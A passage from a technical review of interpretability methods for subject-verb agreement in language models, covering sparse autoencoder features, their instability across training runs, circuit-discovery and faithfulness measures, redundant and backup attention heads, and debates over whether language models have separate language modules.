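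f = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the b's are constant offsets. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The ReLU keeps every feature value at zero or above, and the penalty pushes most of them to exactly zero. Without some limit on active features, a dictionary with more features than dimensions could copy h coordinate by coordinate. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values. Solinsky and Pakhomov used k = 32, so their TopK dictionaries describe each 512-number activation in Pythia-70M with at most 32 features.

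This objective does not refer to grammar or to what the model does with the activation next. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. For example, English nouns are always third person, so a feature labeled "noun" might equally be "third-person noun".

### The part that the features leave out

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly. If dᵢ is the direction of feature i, the full equation has a remainder e:

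h = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

In nearly every part of Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov's dictionaries explained 80% to 90% of the variance. The unexplained 10% to 20% could easily include grammatical number, because an average direction in a space of 512 dimensions carries only about 0.2% of the variance. Explained variance is also a poor sign of a dictionary's quality, because dictionaries for an untrained copy of the model explained about as much.

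The remainder e matters little if the claim is only that a feature has an effect, because the researcher can add (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ to h, where fᵢ′ is the feature's new value, and leave e unchanged.

A claim of sufficiency is harder to test. Suppose a researcher keeps the plural features of "The keys to the cabinet", sets all the other features to zero, and finds that the model still prefers "are". If e is still in place, it may be carrying the plural. If the researcher deletes e as well, the preference may disappear for reasons unrelated to number. A fairer test would take e from the singular sentence, so that any number information in e would count against "are".

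### From features to circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used such dictionaries to explain agreement, linking features from different layers into a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* gives an example of a link in which a "plural subject" feature causes a "plural verb" prediction.

Zeroing tens of thousands of features one by one takes a lot of computing, so Marks and colleagues estimated each effect from a gradient. If a feature has the value a, and m measures the model's preference between two verb forms, then

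IE ≈ a · ∂m/∂a

They averaged the gradient over several values between a and 0, since the true effect is rarely linear. They kept the features and links with the largest estimates, then ablated everything else to see whether m stayed the same. Zero ablation makes more sense for SAE features than for neurons because, as Hanna and Mueller point out, an SAE feature is non-zero only when the activation departs from its mean.

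Hanna and Mueller applied the method to garden-path sentences, which at first suggest the wrong structure. "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed", or with "was", which makes it the subject of a new clause. They looked for the features that determine which continuation Pythia-70M favours, and labelled them all by hand because language models had proved poor at labelling syntactic features.

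For this type of sentence they found 65 features. Many in the later layers were syntactic, such as detectors for object nouns, subject nouns and the ends of subordinate clauses. Those in the early layers mostly detected particular words, such as "the", and other shallow cues. Some influential features were irrelevant to syntax or had no clear interpretation. Features for both readings were active at once, so the model had apparently not selected one.

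A second type, such as "The guitarist knew the song", gave 155 features. Neither set reproduced the model's behaviour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the 65 features scored 3.48 and the 155 scored 0.20. Hanna and Mueller say that they have not captured the full mechanism, and that getting close to 1 would take many hundreds of features. Their evidence supports the claim that syntactic features influence the model's reading, but not that these features are enough to produce it.

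### Number features in Pythia-70M

The most detailed study of agreement that uses SAEs is Solinsky and Pakhomov's, from November 2026. They trained dictionaries on the output of every attention and MLP layer of Pythia-70M, and on its embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token before its first layer. They used three sets of sentence pairs from Marks and colleagues and wrote a fourth with longer sentences.

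The measure of behaviour, B, compares the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of 367 verbs on a logarithmic scale. It uses many verbs rather than only "is" and "are" because a feature might affect those two words through the progressive tense ("is running"). B also gives less weight to changes in which verbs are likely, or in how likely a verb is at all.

For each pair, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", they gave a feature in one sentence the value it had in the other. The strength of removing a plural feature is

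(B of the plural sentence after the swap − B of the plural sentence) / (B of the singular sentence − B of the plural sentence)

A strength of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the swap did as much as changing the noun itself. The strength of adding the feature to the singular sentence is defined in the same way. The table gives the strength of removal, then of addition, for the main plural feature in each model's embeddings. In the last column, the verb has to agree with "dogs".

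| Model | "The dogs in the park" | "The dogs that the woman sees" | "The man that the dogs" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

These effects are large for single features, but they are not shares of a whole. In the middle column, Pythia has eight plural features with removal strengths between 0.20 and 0.64, which add up to 3.60. The features' directions may overlap, so removing one may also remove part of the others. Solinsky and Pakhomov acknowledge that many of their features are probably partly redundant.

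The eight features also differ in meaning. One responds most strongly to words for people, such as "children" and "voters", another to words for objects, such as "lamps" and "buckets", and a third to words from art, religion and communication. This dictionary, at least, has no single "plural noun" feature.

Solinsky and Pakhomov then traced the signal towards the verb. When they set a plural-noun feature in the first MLP layer to the value it takes for a singular subject, a "produce a plural verb" feature in the last layer moved 75% of the way to its own value for a singular subject. The main plural-verb feature also favours Portuguese "são" and French "sont", so it probably reflects more than English spelling.

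Between these two stages, a "plural subject" feature carries the number of the main subject across intervening words. The model copies it to every word of an embedded clause, even where it interferes with agreement. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the feature still makes a plural verb more likely. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature from "mother", the model's preference for singular verbs rose. This is some of their best evidence, since the feature explains the model's mistakes as well as its successes.

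#### Marking a noun and affecting a verb

More features mark plural nouns than affect the verb, so a label based on the words that activate a feature shows only that the information is present. An effect under intervention doesn't establish that the model normally uses the feature either. Solinsky and Pakhomov forced one feature in the fifth MLP layer to a high value at the end of "The dogs that the woman sees", and it strongly promoted plural verbs. But in ordinary runs its value followed the grammatical number of "woman", so the model cannot be using it to match the main verb to "dogs". They now also require a feature's ordinary values to differ clearly between sentences where it should be active and sentences where it should not.

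Shortcuts can also miss features. A search that ranked candidates by a plain gradient, without the averaging that Marks and colleagues use, found only one of three plural-noun features for sentence openings like "The man that the dogs". Swapping the values directly showed that the other two had strong effects. In Gemma and Llama, the gradient missed important embedding features, so every one had to be tested, 16,384 in Gemma and 32,768 in Llama.

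### Is the singular really unmarked?

The search found almost no features for singular nouns. In Pythia-70M they appeared only with the longest sentences, and in the larger models the exhaustive search found just one, in Llama, with a strength of 0.32 in both directions. Partly for this reason, Solinsky and Pakhomov regard the singular as the default, and they compare this with evidence that plural is the marked number in human languages.

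The findings on verb features are less consistent. Their abstract describes features for producing a singular verb as less effective, but their results identify one that promotes singular verbs by default. A plural subject leads to a plural verb mainly by suppressing that feature.

The stronger effect of removal only weakly supports the inference. For Llama's main feature, addition had the stronger effect in all three sentence types. Removal could also have a stronger effect if the model needs several plural signals together before it produces a plural verb, since adding just one would then do little.

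The scarcity of singular features did hold in all three models, but it could come from the dictionary. Solinsky and Pakhomov reason that SAE features are not supposed to go below zero, so a model that marked the singular should give the dictionary a feature that is high on singular nouns. This does not follow. Imagine a perfectly symmetrical model, in which plural nouns have a reading of +1 along a direction v and singular nouns −1. A dictionary could describe this in two ways:

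- It has a "noun" feature, a "plural" feature along v and a "singular" feature along −v. Every noun then needs two active features.
- It builds −v into the "noun" feature and has a "plural" feature that adds 2v. Singular nouns then need one active feature and plural nouns two.

If 30% of nouns are plural, the second dictionary uses 1.3 features per noun on average instead of 2. A TopK rule limits the number of active features, so it favours the second dictionary, which has no singular feature even though the model treats singular and plural alike. If singular nouns were rarer, the same rule would favour a dictionary with no plural feature.

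One test would be to train a new dictionary on text with more plural nouns than singular ones and see whether the asymmetry reverses. Another, which needs no dictionary, would be to measure where words without number, such as adverbs, fall along the line between singular and plural nouns. They should lie near the singular end if the singular is the model's default, and near the middle if the model is symmetrical. Until someone runs such tests, the inference about the models is plausible but unproven.

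### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much an SAE's random initial weights affect the features it learns. They trained pairs of TopK SAEs that differed only in the random seed, and matched each feature in one with a partner in the other. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

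Dictionaries from different training runs shared only 42% of their features in an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, where each had 32,768 features, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a convincing label does not mean that another run would find the same feature.

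The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs on Gemma-2-2B with a run on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one kind of SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as in the large run, but only 2% of its features closely matched the large run's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. They advise researchers to check reproducibility when studying individual features.

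Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature recurred across runs. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5% of them. Features recurred more consistently than in Paulo and Belrose's study, probably in part because these dictionaries were half the size.

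Removing the stable features also damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatic labels for stable features more often described phrases and syntactic roles, while those for unstable features often described fragments of words. A GPT-2 with random weights had almost no stable features, though many of its features still got high interpretability scores.

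Together, the unstable features covered much the same subspace in every run, so they were not pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 features shared two dimensions. The SAEs found the shared plane but divided it differently each time. If number features behave like this, a claim about the subspace may be true even though a claim about any one feature depends on the seed.

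Older SAEs that used a penalty instead of TopK had more stable features. In one comparison, 81% of their features were stable, but they explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs. A researcher who wants to name individual features might reasonably accept the lower explained variance.

### Features that split or absorb one another

A large dictionary may replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called splitting. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect splitting in their own results, because two plural-noun features in the first MLP layer had almost the same effects on everything after them. Ablating only one feature in such a pair can make both look unimportant.

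Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from a 2024 paper by Chanin and colleagues, in which a dictionary has one feature for words that start with "L" and another for the word "lion". The general feature may then not activate on "lion". Building the first letter into the "lion" direction lets the dictionary use one fewer active feature, much as building the singular into "noun" can.

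In subject-verb agreement, absorption could leave a "plural" feature active on most plural nouns but inactive on "children", because a separate "children" feature already includes the plural. Removing the "plural" feature would then leave the verb after "children" unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model handles irregular plurals by another mechanism. Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on less data often had less absorption than the one trained on 500 million tokens.

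Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They argue that if a model's activations are sparse sums of fixed features, larger dictionaries should recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and found that about 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes, as expected from feature splitting, but returned in the largest dictionaries alongside the narrow ones.

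This is good evidence that splitting need not be permanent. But the two models tested turn whole texts into vectors for uses such as search, and the tests of broad and narrow features covered prefixes, places and species, not grammar. Still, the theory suggests that a feature as common as "plural" should be less prone to splitting than most.

### Comparisons with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations built from 3,200 known features. The features varied widely in frequency, and about 20 were active at a time. All four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This fits Peng and colleagues' theory and is a problem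 for anyone studying a rare construction.

They then used real models to compare trained SAEs with versions whose directions stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts without side effects.

The closest matches generally came from a version that could still learn a good deal, so the result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears. That version's directions had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their random starts, which leaves room for a component of 0.6 in any new direction. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically overlap with the plural direction by only about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the editing score fell to between 0.57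 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict against SAEs.

Learned features have already failed a comparison with random directions in one study of agreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov examined an attention head that helps carry the plural from the subject to the verb, and removed each of 1,024 learned features from the vector that determines where the head attends. About 11.0% of these removals weakened the link between subject and verb by more than half. Removing random directions did so 11.6% of the time, and Solinsky and Pakhomov abandoned that part of the analysis.

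### What to report before naming a feature as the cause

A researcher who wants to write "this feature makes the verb plural" should report at least the following:

- the layer, the kind and size of the dictionary, its training data, the variance it explains, and what happened to the remainder during the intervention
- the feature's ordinary values after singular and plural subjects, including any nouns on which it stays silent
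- the effects of removal and addition separately, using values from real sentences
- the effect of an equally large change along random directions
- how often a close match appears in dictionaries trained from other seeds, and whether the match has the same effect on the verb

Solinsky and Pakhomov's evidence for an effect on the verb is strong because they do well on ordinary values and on removal and addition. They report no comparison between seeds, so it is less certain that their features are the model's own units. If a feature fails that comparison but the subspace around it recurs in every dictionary, the researcher should make the claim about the subspace and test it with subspace methods.

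## Claims about circuits: shared parts and backup paths

A model might hold the subject's grammatical number in neurons, directions or learned features. A claim about a circuit also covers how that number gets from the noun to the verb. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task, so anyone who names one claims that it is sufficient for that behaviour, and usually that it is necessary too.

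Claims about circuits are hard to test because circuits are often entangled. Ablating a shared component damages several abilities, while ablating one with a backup may change nothing.

### The model as a graph

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) describes the usual way to represent a model as a graph. The nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the final output. Every component adds its output to the residual stream and every later component takes the sum as input, so an edge runs from each component to every later one. GPT-2 Small has 11,611 edges, and a circuit is a subset of them.

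The direct way to find the subset is to patch the edges one at a time. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the value each edge carries with its value from another prompt, and removes the edges whose replacement makes the least difference. It is slow because every test needs a separate run of the model.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

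score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇m

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt and z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted one. The gradient ∇m gives the rate at which the measure m changes with each number in the input of v. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are.

A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, much as Marks and colleagues did for features. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) point out in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that EAP-IG gives every step the same weight, even if the activation hardly moves during some of them. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the steps and rises to 1 in the second, while the gradient of m with respect to it is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives the activation a score of 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Their method,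 CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moves in that step, which gives 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. This score is better because the activation never moved while m was sensitive to it.

Whichever score they use, researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute values, because an edge that pushes the model towards the wrong verb is also part of the mechanism.

### Faithfulness

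To test a circuit, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but lets every edge outside the circuit carry its value from the corrupted prompt. Each component then receives a mixture:

input of v = (current outputs along circuit edges) + (corrupted outputs along all other edges)

Wu, Tonin and Cevher use "The book on the table" as the clean prompt and "The books on the table" as the corrupted one. The measure m is the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs. With invented numbers:

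| Run | m |
|---|---|
| Full model, "The book on the table" | 0.50 |
| Full model, "The books on the table" | −0.50 |
| "The book on the table", with all edges outside the circuit at their values for "The books on the table" | 0.35 |

Faithfulness is the change in behaviour that the circuit produces, divided by the change that the full model produces:

F = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (0.35 + 0.50) / (0.50 + 0.50) = 0.85

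An empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. A score above 1 means that the circuit lacks edges that work against the right verb. The scale is easy to misread because, in this example, a faithfulness of 0.5 would put m at zero, where the model favors neither verb.

The ratio can also become very large when the full model's preference barely changes between two prompts. If that preference changes by only 0.02 and the circuit's changes by 0.07, F is 3.5, although the two changes differ by just 0.05. Wu, Tonin and Cevher attribute many of the extreme scores for single sentences to the definition of the measure rather than to bad circuits.

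A more serious problem is that some researchers test a larger circuit than the one they report. They keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit, including many edges that the search had rejected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared the two procedures in Pythia models and found that keeping these extra edges raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

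Hanna and colleagues describe circuits as both necessary and sufficient, but faithfulness tests only sufficiency. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.85 may leave out a second path that could perform the same function. To test necessity, a researcher has to corrupt the circuit instead and leave everything else intact.

### What an arrow in a circuit means

The arrows from the noun to the verb in a circuit diagram do not guarantee that each component influences everything downstream. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. The boulder does not cause the hiker's survival, however, since the hiker would have lived without it. Similarly, component A in a network can strongly affect B, and B can strongly affect the verb, yet changing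 A can leave the verb unchanged because A also triggers something that cancels B's effect.

Mueller advises reading each edge as a claim about its two ends, unless all the information has to pass through the component in between. A search that keeps only components that affect the final output will also miss how the model builds its intermediate steps. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a "next number" feature in the fourth layer with nothing leading into it. When Mueller made that feature's activation the target of the search, he found a chain from features for particular numbers to features for sequences of numbers to features for increasing sequences. A researcher who finds a "plural subject" feature with no visible source could do the same.

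### Shared components

Suppose a search for the agreement circuit finds an attention head, and patching it reliably changes the verb. The head may copy many kinds of information about an earlier noun to the current position, including its number, its gender and whether it is a name, so calling it the agreement head could be misleading.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick gave an early demonstration of such reuse in 2024. They studied a task in which GPT-2 Medium reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one of them. The circuit for this task shares many mechanisms with the circuit for indirect object identification, the name task in Makelov and colleagues' experiment.

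Hanna and colleagues studied five newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each model, every circuit they found included every MLP, for tasks from verb agreement to recalling capital cities. An MLP's presence in the agreement circuit is therefore not evidence that it has a special role in agreement.

Comparing two prompts that differ only in grammatical number cannot show whether a head is also used for other tasks, so the researcher has to test those tasks too, each with its own pair of prompts. If the head also matters for names and pronouns, the evidence supports "this head is involved in agreement". Calling it "the agreement head" claims that it is specific to agreement, which requires the usual comparison with matched heads.

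### Two heads, either of which is enough

Redundancy causes the opposite error, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy case. Philosophers call an effect overdetermined if it has several causes, each sufficient by itself. For example, if two people throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once, neither throw makes a difference, because the bottle would have broken without it.

In a hypothetical model, heads A and B can both carry the plural in "The books on the table". The table shows how strongly the model prefers a plural verb, where 0 is its level for "The book on the table" and 1 is its ordinary level for the plural prompt. In the last column, A normally carries the plural alone, and B becomes active only if A fails.

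| Intervention | Either head is enough | Both are required | Each adds half | B is a backup for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural prompt, A from the singular run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plural prompt, B from the singular run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plural prompt, both from the singular run | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural prompt, A from the singular run, B held at its ordinary value | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Singular prompt, A from the plural run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
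| Singular prompt, B from the plural run | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

As the first two rows show, single ablations miss both heads when either is enough. Joint ablation reveals the redundancy. One way to express it is as an interaction:

interaction = loss without A and B − loss without A − loss without B

This is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either head is enough, 0 when each adds half, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when both are required. The fourth and sixth rows can distinguish two parallel heads from a head and its backup, which joint ablation cannot do.

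The interaction also depends on the measure. Suppose each head adds 3 to the difference between the logits of "are" and "is" (a logit is the score the model converts into a probability). If these are the only two options, the probability of "are" is 99.8% with both heads, 95.3% with one and 50% with neither. The heads look redundant in probabilities, because removing one lowers the probability by 4.5 points and removing both lowers it by nearly 50. But their effects add up in logits, so a claim of redundancy should hold on that scale too.

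#### How search methods handle redundancy

When two heads are redundant, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. The circuit is faithful but incomplete, and a small change in the prompts may change which head it includes.

The gradient methods behave differently. Suppose that A and B each rise evenly from 0 to 1 between the singular and the plural prompt, and that the preference for a plural verb is A + B, up to a maximum of 1. At the plural prompt the preference is at its maximum, so the gradient is zero and EAP gives both heads a score of 0. EAP-IG averages the gradient over the whole path between the two prompts and gives each head 0.5, so it detects heads that patching one at a time would miss. But it also gives each head 0.5 when both are required, or when each adds half. Its scores can be used to choose which heads to test, but the joint ablations are needed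 to determine how the heads combine.

Neither method finds a backup head, because the score multiplies the gradient by the change in the head's output between the two ordinary runs, and a backup head is inactive in both.

#### How common is it?

Mueller argues that redundancy is common in trained networks, because researchers can remove much of a network without a serious loss of performance, and he cites evidence of it for syntactic agreement. But he concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so each component still makes a measurable difference, though it may fall below the researcher's cut-off.

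Backup behaviour is better documented. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect object identification, and McGrath and colleagues called a similar compensation the Hydra effect. Philosophers call this pattern preemption, as when one rock breaks a bottle that another would have hit a moment later.

Mueller says that simple ablation would find the main component in such a case and miss only the backup. This is true if the backup compensates only partly. If it compensates fully, ablating the main component also changes nothing, as the table shows. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of 70% for the share of the loss that other components make up. At that level, a head that normally supplies the whole preference will seem to supply 30% of it.

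There are too many combinations of components to test them all. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which ablates the most important component, then finds the next most important one in the damaged model, and so on. He also recommends forcing inactive components to high values to see whether the behaviour appears. That would find a backup head, but it could also produce the behaviour through a path that the model never uses, like the misleading patches that Makelov and colleagues described. Checking that the head reaches such values by itself when the main component is missing would help rule this out.

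A varied set of prompts also helps. Mueller imagines one neuron for geographical terms and another for political terms, both of which make country names more likely. The two neurons look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but behave differently on a broader one.

### Does language have its own network?

Sharing and redundancy both make it harder to tell whether the components behind grammar are separate from those behind other abilities. Neuroscientists have found regions of the human brain that respond strongly to language but only weakly to arithmetic or computer code. Researchers have looked for similarly specialized components in language models, and their answers depend a good deal on their methods.

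AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a test from neuroscience. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 made-up words, and selected the coordinates of the residual stream whose activations were most reliably higher for the sentences. They then zeroed these coordinates in ten models and measured performance on BLiMP and two other language benchmarks.

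Zeroing 0.125% of units, about 164 in Llama 3 8B, caused a large drop (an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units). With 1% zeroed, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but with random units zeroed, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog."

The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. The team selected reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Ablating the reasoning units had the expected effects in only three of the ten models, and ablating the social units did so in only four.

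Besides making the usual objection to zeroing, Hanna and colleagues suspect that the selection picked up some of the few units in these models whose values are up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Interfering with such units is known to be disastrous. The selection used a t-test, which divides by a unit's variability, so a large value alone would not earn a high rank. But AlKhamissi and colleagues compared their units only with random ones, and controls with equally large activations would have settled the question.

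Even if the objection fails, the experiment does not separate language from reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand its input and so fails every task posed in words. The same failures would occur if a single system served all these abilities.

#### Formal and functional tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits for two groups of five tasks. One group tests the form of language, including subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender and the plurals of made-up words. The other, which they call functional, includes tracking objects, comparing years and recalling capitals. For each task, they used EAP-IG on 500 examples to find the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The agreement circuit was the smallest, with 0.71% of the model's edges on average.

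They compared the circuits using two measures. The Jaccard index is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is the score of one task's circuit on another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median Jaccard index | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
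| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

By the Jaccard index, the circuits for formal tasks overlap with one another only slightly more than with the circuits for functional tasks. But differences in circuit size also lower the index. The circuit for coloured objects has 3.00% of the edges, so even if it contained the whole agreement circuit, the index would be only about 0.24. Two random circuits of these sizes would score below 0.01, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce. It does not seem to come from the functional tasks being worded in English, because circuits for bare sums and for repeating random tokens overlapped with the formal circuits nearly as much (0.09 on average).

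Cross-task faithfulness separates the tasks more clearly. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the five formal tasks formed their own cluster. Repeating the analysis with whole components or single neurons instead of edges made the result even clearer. They conclude that formal tasks may share mechanisms, although no single region serves them all.

Circuits for two formal tasks resemble each other more than they resemble circuits for functional tasks, but the size of the effect calls for some caution, because most of these circuits cannot perform each other's tasks. In the example with "the book on the table", a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.11 would leave m at −0.39, so the model would still clearly prefer the wrong verb.

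#### Ablations across 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report a much sharper separation in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks in four domains. For every task, they estimated each MLP neuron's effect from its gradient and selected the top 0.1%. They then patched those neurons while the model did each of the other 45 tasks, giving 2,070 combinations. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

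| Neurons selected for a task in | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues patched each neuron by replacing its value with its value on an alternative version of the same problem, such as 86 + 16 instead of 86 + 15. Such patches miss neurons that behave the same way on both versions, but the researchers obtained similar results when they set the neurons to their mean or to zero, which also removes information the two versions share. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical mistakes, but their reasoning stayed largely sound.

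This seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose models collapsed, but the two teams removed different things. AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed up to 1% of the residual-stream units that respond more to sentences than to nonsense, and such units may carry any information about meaningful text. Han and colleagues removed a tenth of that share, in the MLPs, and chose neurons that carry particular grammatical contrasts.

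The disagreement with Hanna and colleagues over whether language tasks belong together may partly reflect the choice of tasks. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement, three of them between determiners and nouns, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues had already found that different kinds of agreement share units. Some of what looks like a language system may therefore be an agreement system, and figures with one agreement task instead of five would help check this. Han and colleagues also tested only whether the neurons are necessary, whereas a circuit's faithfulness shows whether it can do the task by itself.

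### Double dissociations without modules

Researchers who study brain injuries have long inferred function from damage. If a patient loses one ability and keeps another, that is weak evidence that the two depend on different parts of the brain, because the lost ability may simply be more demanding. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) compares this to a bad knee that stops someone from running but not from walking. A double dissociation, in which different damage produces the reverse pattern, rules out that explanation, and many neuropsychologists have taken it as evidence of separate modules. Kong and colleagues found a double dissociation in Llama and Mistral, and the results of Han and colleagues have the same form.

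In 1995, David Plaut showed that the inference can fail. He trained a network to map a word's spelling to its meaning. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they made better use of the connections that let the meaning units support one another. Abstract words depended more on the connections from spelling. Damage to the spelling connections mostly harmed abstract words and damage to the meaning connections mostly harmed concrete ones, even though the network had no module for either kind of word.

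Random damage to one of these sets of connections could also produce either pattern. Malharin and colleagues partly replicated this in a simpler network with 80 words, using 100 damaged copies as simulated patients. When they removed spelling connections, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to the meaning connections disproportionately harmed only concrete words, so even this simple network had developed some specialisation.

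*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* gives a statistical explanation for double dissociations like those found in a single set of connections. Random damage produces a bell curve of differences between two abilities, and selecting cases from both tails yields a double dissociation. The same kind of selection can mislead researchers who search thousands of neurons for the most selective ones and do not retest them on new sentences. It does not explain the results of Han and colleagues, which are averages over all combinations of tasks.

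Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, defends a version of the older view. In his simulations, networks without modules produced only single dissociations, as long as they were large enough that no single unit acted as a module. Regular items survived damage better than irregular ones, and the reverse never occurred. He regards Plaut's result as compatible with this and attributes the disagreement to terminology. But he allows one exception, a double dissociation between frequent irregular items and rare regular ones, so comparisons between types of agreement should match word frequency.

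He also warns that two tasks may draw on one resource in different ways. Light damage may then hurt one task more and heavy damage the other, which looks like a double dissociation if the two "patients" have different amounts of damage. In a language model, researchers can easily check for this by ablating increasing shares of each set of neurons and comparing the full performance curves for both tasks.

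Plaut showed that a double dissociation does not prove that modules exist. He did not show that language models lack them, and his network was tiny. Han and colleagues can fairly conclude that some neurons matter much more for their language tasks than for reasoning. They have less support for calling the architecture modular, because a division of labour along some other line could produce the same losses. The psychologist Nick Chater argues that we should judge each such inference on its own merits, with the help of other evidence.

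Attention heads might divide by distance rather than by type of agreement, with one group carrying information over long distances and another over short ones. Verbs are often far from their subjects, while a determiner such as "these" is usually next to its noun. Ablating the long-distance heads would then mostly harm subject-verb agreement, and ablating the short-distance heads would mostly harm determiner-noun agreement. A researcher might report a separate module for each type of agreement, although neither group is specific to one type. Sentences that reverse the usual distances would expose the mistake. Without the long-distance heads, the model should still get "the books are" right but start to fail on "these very old and badly damaged books".

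## Repeating the analysis

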